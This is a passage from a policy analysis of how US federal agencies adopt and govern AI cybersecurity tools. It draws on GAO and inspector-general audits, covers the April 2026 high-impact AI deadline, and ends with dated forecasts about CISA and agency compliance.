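Only the last three orders required a lasting capability. Agencies did badly on logging and device inventories and fairly well on EDR, so "most deadlines" means two out of three. Even if the three were a random sample of such orders, two misses would be compatible with a true failure rate anywhere from about 9 to 99 percent. The pattern is believable because agencies gave specific reasons for the delays, such as the cost of storage and equipment too old to adapt, and those reasons apply to more than one order.

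### Agencies adopt AI quickly

One important difference from logging is that agencies have not been slow to start using AI. GAO cites a government count in which federal use of AI more than doubled from 2023 to 2024. At the agencies GAO examined, use of generative AI, which produces text or images, grew about ninefold. The trend in security outside government is similar. Journal of Accountancy's *As AI use in cybersecurity rises, so do the risks* describes a 2026 survey by the SANS Institute, a security training company, that found the share of security and IT professionals actively using AI in their cybersecurity strategy rose from 50 to 78 percent in a year. Respondents also reported more failures, though some increase was likely with so many more users.

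Some defensive tools also require agencies to build very little. An agency that already runs an EDR product may get AI features in an update. DiMolfetta's *Microsoft brings AI vulnerability-hunting tool to government cloud* (2026) reports that Microsoft is offering selected agencies a preview of MDASH, whose AI agents look for software vulnerabilities and check which ones an intruder could exploit. Turning on a feature like that is more like installing EDR than overhauling a department's logging.

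So the earlier record carries over to running an AI tool well, but not to acquiring one. The agency still has to supply the tool with records, set its permissions, act on what it finds and notice when it goes wrong. If that work lags as logging did, agencies will get AI tools early but won't have working defenses until later. Audits of agencies' AI so far have found much the same thing.

### What auditors found

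GAO's *Fully Implementing Key Practices Could Help DHS Ensure Responsible Use for Cybersecurity* (2024) examined the AI that DHS used for its own cybersecurity work. DHS's 2022 inventory listed 21 uses of AI, two of them for cybersecurity, but officials told the auditors that one of the two wasn't AI. DHS's process for reviewing entries didn't include checking whether they were AI.

The other was a CISA tool that detects personal information so that it isn't shared unnecessarily. GAO graded CISA's management of the tool on 11 practices. CISA had fully adopted four, adopted five to varying degrees, and done nothing on two, which were recording where the tool's data came from and assessing whether the data were reliable. GAO was grading management, so the tool may have worked well, but CISA could not have shown that it did. CISA would also be the agency checking everyone else's AI defenses.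 DHS agreed with all eight of GAO's recommendations, and GAO lists them all as open.

USDA OIG's *Cybersecurity of Artificial Intelligence Technology at USDA* (2026) covers a larger sample, all 82 AI uses that the Department of Agriculture had in operation. Department rules require a senior official to accept a system's remaining risk and formally authorize it before it runs. Of the 82 uses, 73 (89 percent) had no such authorization. Two of the nine authorized uses lacked required documents, leaving seven with both authorization and the required documents. The inspector general said this happened because the department had "prioritized AI implementation over cybersecurity and governance controls".

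The inspector general also checked seven requirements of M-25-21, OMB's April 2025 memorandum on agencies' use of AI. The department had met four of them by appointing a chief AI officer, writing a compliance plan, and publishing a strategy and an inventory. It had not updated its policies, written a generative AI policy, or put in place the minimum safeguards for its riskiest AI. An appointment or a publication was enough to meet each of the first four requirements, though two of the three it missed also called for documents. The inventory relied entirely on reports from each tool's owners, and the inspector general could not verify that it was complete.

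Agencies' AI inventories have had gaps and errors for years. GAO (2023) found incomplete or inaccurate entries in 15 of the 20 inventories it reviewed. GAO's *IRS Actions Needed to Address Skills Gaps, Information Quality, and Strategic Management* (2026) reports that the IRS's inventory grew from 10 uses in August 2022 to 126 in June 2025, but still left out several AI tools that contractors supplied to help build criminal cases.

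The clearest case of agencies meeting a deadline with incomplete work comes from critical infrastructure. The agencies responsible for sectors such as energy and water had to give DHS an assessment of AI risks in each sector by January 2024. According to GAO's *DHS Needs to Improve Risk Assessment Guidance for Critical Infrastructure Sectors* (2024), they submitted the assessments as required, but none fully covered the six activities that GAO considers the basis of a sound assessment. This was partly because of DHS's guidance.

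Agriculture and the Small Business Administration were two of the three agencies that met the 2023 logging deadline. But FedScoop's *SBA gets another push to step up its AI game* (2026) reports that the Small Business Administration's inspector general found no finished AI strategy and a governance board that had never met. Success with one capability evidently doesn't carry over to the next, so a good logging record is a poor predictor of how an agency will manage AI defenses.

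### The April 2026 deadline for high-impact AI

M-25-21 also set a deadline that resembles the ones CISA might set for AI defenses. By April 3, 2026, agencies had to apply minimum safeguards to "high-impact" AI or stop using it. AI is high-impact if its output is a principal basis for decisions that significantly affect, for example, public safety or a person's access to housing or credit. The safeguards include testing before use, monitoring for harm, staff training and a way for people to appeal.

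FedScoop's *AI risk management deadline hits federal agencies. Not all were ready* describes the responses reporters got when they asked 28 agencies about the deadline.

| Response to the deadline | Agencies |
|---|---|
| Reported meeting the requirements | Labor, Veterans Affairs |
| Reported that safeguards were in place, though its inventory showed unfinished steps | NASA |
| Met some requirements | State |
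| Relabeled AI as not high-impact | Energy, Environmental Protection Agency |
| Listed no high-impact AI | National Science Foundation, Nuclear Regulatory Commission, Small Business Administration |
| Neither replied nor posted an updated inventory | Commerce, Health and Human Services, Homeland Security, Justice, Transportation |

Homeland Security had been in a partial shutdown for more than 50 days, which explains some of its silence. Veterans Affairs, which had by far the most to do, filled in the required details for 90 uses and moved four others back to a pre-deployment stage or retired them. The deadline seems to have made a real difference there. But FedScoop also reported that the department's inspector general found clinical staff using AI chat tools without proper oversight, in a review that ended in February 2026. The department may have fixed this by April, or may not have considered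 the chat tools high-impact.

Relabeling is the easiest way to meet a deadline like this. An agency can instead use a waiver, which it must report publicly, but FedScoop found that few agencies had done so. Energy relabeled two versions of Copilot, Microsoft's AI assistant, and was probably right to do so if staff used them for ordinary office work. The Small Business Administration's position is harder to defend. It listed no high-impact AI, and its inventory omitted a pilot to flag possibly fraudulent pandemic loans. Its inspector general thought the pilot qualified as high-impact, but the agency's managers disagreed. Outsiders can't check a label without knowing what staff do with the tool's output.

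An AI defense could fall outside these rules. A tool that sorts alerts for an analyst probably isn't high-impact, while one that can disconnect the controls of a dam might be. If CISA wrote a directive with similar categories, agencies would have a reason to describe their tools as belonging to the category with fewer duties.

### Whether CISA could supply the tools

If CISA ran AI defenses as a shared service, agencies would have much less to build. In June 2026, CISA's acting director, Nick Andersen, said it would give agencies "specific artificial intelligence platform access" by the end of that week, Cybersecurity Dive reported. Officials had also considered having CISA scan agencies' networks with Mythos, Anthropic's flaw-finding model (Kelley, *White House discussions are weighing giving CISA Mythos access*, 2026). CISA got full access to a preview of the model that month but had no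 clear White House guidance on it, according to sources in DiMolfetta's *CISA now has full Mythos Preview access, people familiar say* (2026).

The best objection to the pessimistic argument is that a central scan would make AI defense work like patching. CISA would find the flaw, tell the agency and scan again to confirm the repair, much as it did under BOD 15-01, so agencies would have little opportunity to overstate their progress. A central service would also record which agencies used it and what they did about its findings, which would largely address the concern about checking inside networks.

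But agencies would still have to make the repairs. Suppose an agency receives 40 serious findings a month and can fix 28 on time, or 70 percent. If a better scanner finds 80 and the agency still fixes 28, its on-time rate drops to 35 percent. The agency would be safer only if it used the longer list to pick more dangerous flaws to fix.

Earlier shared services also depended on work by each agency. Four years after EINSTEIN's blocking version began, officials at 13 of 23 agencies said some of their traffic still bypassed its sensors. Security Magazine's *GAO: DHS and selected agencies need to address cybersecurity shortcomings* reports problems at all three agencies whose use of the Continuous Diagnostics and Mitigation tools GAO reviewed. A central AI service would probably spread faster than tools each agency bought for itself, but would probably still miss the parts of networks that agencies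 had not connected.

### Whether AI can replace the missing staff

Agencies blamed some of their earlier delays on a shortage of skilled people, and AI can now do part of that work. GAO's *AI and Cybersecurity* (2026) describes defenders using generative AI to find flaws in source code and quickly review large amounts of network data. A tool that reads every alert overnight would have helped the agency whose staff left an alert unread for 16 days.

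Agencies blamed money and storage for their logging delays about twice as often as they blamed staffing. AI can write the rules for sorting logs, but it can't fund log storage or make a manufacturer support an old firewall.

AI also creates work, because someone has to decide what each tool may do, test it and accept the risk of running it. AI agents could draft most of the documents, but a senior official has to decide whether to authorize the tool. Agencies have also been losing the people who know how to supervise AI. One research group at the IRS lost 63 employees who had worked on AI full-time or part-time, and the agency had no plan to replace their skills. Oliverio (2026) reported in *Pentagon AI oversight office struggles to keep pace with department's ambitions* that the office overseeing the military's responsible use of AI had filled 3 of its 10 positions by February 2026.

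Rudolf Rojas, a security lead at the Department of Agriculture, said that keeping a human in the loop was "untenable" because "we just don't have the resources anymore" (Will, 2026, *Keeping a human in the AI loop is 'untenable' due to cuts*). He would give AI agents minimal privileges and let them run alone only where an agency had a strong risk management framework and had analyzed its networks. Those conditions are sensible, but five months earlier his department's inspector general had reported that most of the department's AI lacked authorization. The department was also still developing a process for assessing AI before it goes on the network, and didn't expect to finish until December 31, 2026.

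Waiting for enough staff is also risky. The National Academies' *Implications of AI for Cybersecurity* (2026) concludes that AI will probably favor attackers in the near term, and warns that important systems without AI-enabled defenses would face attacks on a scale that people can't handle. If so, agencies will have to let AI replace some labor whether or not they are ready. The staffing objection is therefore partly right. AI should shorten the delays caused by too few analysts, but not those caused by lack of money, old equipment and unmade decisions.

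### Whether outside measurement would help

Agencies got much faster at closing critical flaws within a year of DHS starting its weekly reports under BOD 15-01. If someone measured AI defenses as often, adoption might speed up too, and it would be harder to overstate in reports.

Flaws are easier to measure than defenses, because a scanner can check whether a flaw is still there. GAO and the National Academies both found no widely accepted way to evaluate what AI can do in cybersecurity, so an outsider can't yet give a product a trustworthy score. But CISA could still plant harmless programs that look suspicious and time the response. This would give agency heads a number to compare from month to month.

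The gains may not last without attention. On-time patching fell back almost to its starting level in the fourth year, even though the weekly reports continued. Staff might also learn to recognize the planted programs, so CISA would have to keep changing them.

### How much weight the audits can bear

Auditors tend to look where they expect trouble, and they write up what needs fixing. For example, Nextgov/FCW's *DHS must do more to appropriately govern AI, watchdog finds* (2025) reports that the inspector general praised the department for appointing a chief AI officer and checking its inventory, then listed 20 areas for improvement. The headline reflects only the improvements needed.

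This bias affects some of the evidence more than the rest. GAO chose the 12 agencies in its directives audit at random, and the logging audit covered all 23 large civilian agencies, so neither sample was selected for failures. Agriculture's inspector general reviewed all 82 AI uses for authorization, but hand-picked eight that looked risky to check whether the department had assessed its high-impact AI. The department had no proper record of assessing those eight, which is a bad sign, but this doesn't show what share of all its AI has the same problem.

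A bigger weakness is that almost none of these AI audits cover defensive tools. Most cover tools that process loans, tax returns or office documents, and different teams run those tools than watch for intruders. Security staff may take more care with their own tools. The only direct evidence is the DHS audit, which covers one small tool at one agency.

The record supports a narrower conclusion than the pessimistic one. Agencies will probably acquire AI defenses quickly, add the controls around them late, and report the acquisition accurately. Whether anyone mistakes acquisition for protection will depend on the questions on the reporting form.

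### Forecasts

These odds are rough judgments, but each forecast has a sign that anyone could check.

| Forecast | Where to look | Odds |
|---|---|---|
| If CISA orders agencies to install an AI tool by a date, at least 16 of the 23 large civilian agencies will report having done so within three months of the deadline | CISA or GAO figures | 75% |
| The first audit to check ten or more of those reports will find at least one that the evidence doesn't support | GAO or inspector general audit | 75% |
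| In CISA's progress reports through October 2027, AI services will appear as numbers of users or tools, with no detection rate from simulated attacks | CISA's published reports | 80% |
| At least 10 of GAO's 19 logging recommendations from 2023 will still be open at the end of 2027 | GAO's recommendation page | 85% |
| Agriculture will still have at least one of its four AI recommendations open on May 12, 2027, a year after the report | The inspector general's list of open recommendations | 65% |
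| Auditors will find AI in use at Health and Human Services that lacks a required review or is missing from its inventory | HHS OIG | 90% |

The first two forecasts apply only if CISA issues such an order. The odds for the second are based on the 2016 firewall directive, where 2 of 12 agencies could not show that they had finished. If one in six reports were unsupported, an audit of ten reports would find at least one unsupported report about 84 percent of the time. The true rate could be much lower, so the forecast is 75 percent.

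CISA's October 2026 strategy set out a year of service reviews and progress reporting, so its reports have a schedule, according to DiMolfetta's *CISA plans service review, sharper focus on critical infrastructure threats* (2026). The forecast about logging recommendations matters for AI because tools that read logs can't work without them. GAO now judges those recommendations against the 2026 memorandum, which is easier to meet than the old one. If agencies close more than nine of them, they are laying the groundwork for these tools faster than they ever have. The Health and Human Services audit, HHS OIG's *Audit of HHS Governance of Artificial Intelligence*, is already under way, so it would be very surprising if the forecast about it were wrong.

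Three features of a program should make it do better, and each could fail its own test.

If CISA planted test programs every month and sent each agency its response time, the median time should fall by at least half within a year, since the median time to close a critical flaw fell by more than that under BOD 15-01. The forecast is wrong if the time falls by less than a quarter, or if agencies that only filled in a form are just as fast when CISA first tests them. This forecast has the best evidence behind it and is about 75 percent likely to be right.

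An agency that installs updates in stages, and pauses to check for problems between them, should never lose more than about a fifth of its computers to one bad update. That limit is nearly certain because it follows from the size of the stages. It is much less certain that an agency will learn from a pilot. Biometric Update's *GAO warns federal AI procurement is repeating the same mistakes* reports that four of the biggest buyers, including DHS and the Defense Department, weren't systematically collecting lessons from their AI purchases. Changes to a tool's permissions or settings after a pilot are a useful sign of learning. If most agencies change nothing, the pilots probably aren't testing much.

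Agencies with money set aside for analysts should review a larger share of serious alerts within a day than agencies without it, by perhaps 20 percentage points. The odds of this are only about 60 percent. EDR, which CISA helped pay for, spread much faster than logging, but it also had an easier target, so it is hard to tell how much the money helped. If agencies without the extra analysts do just as well because AI reads the alerts for them, then the staffing objection was stronger than the earlier record suggests.
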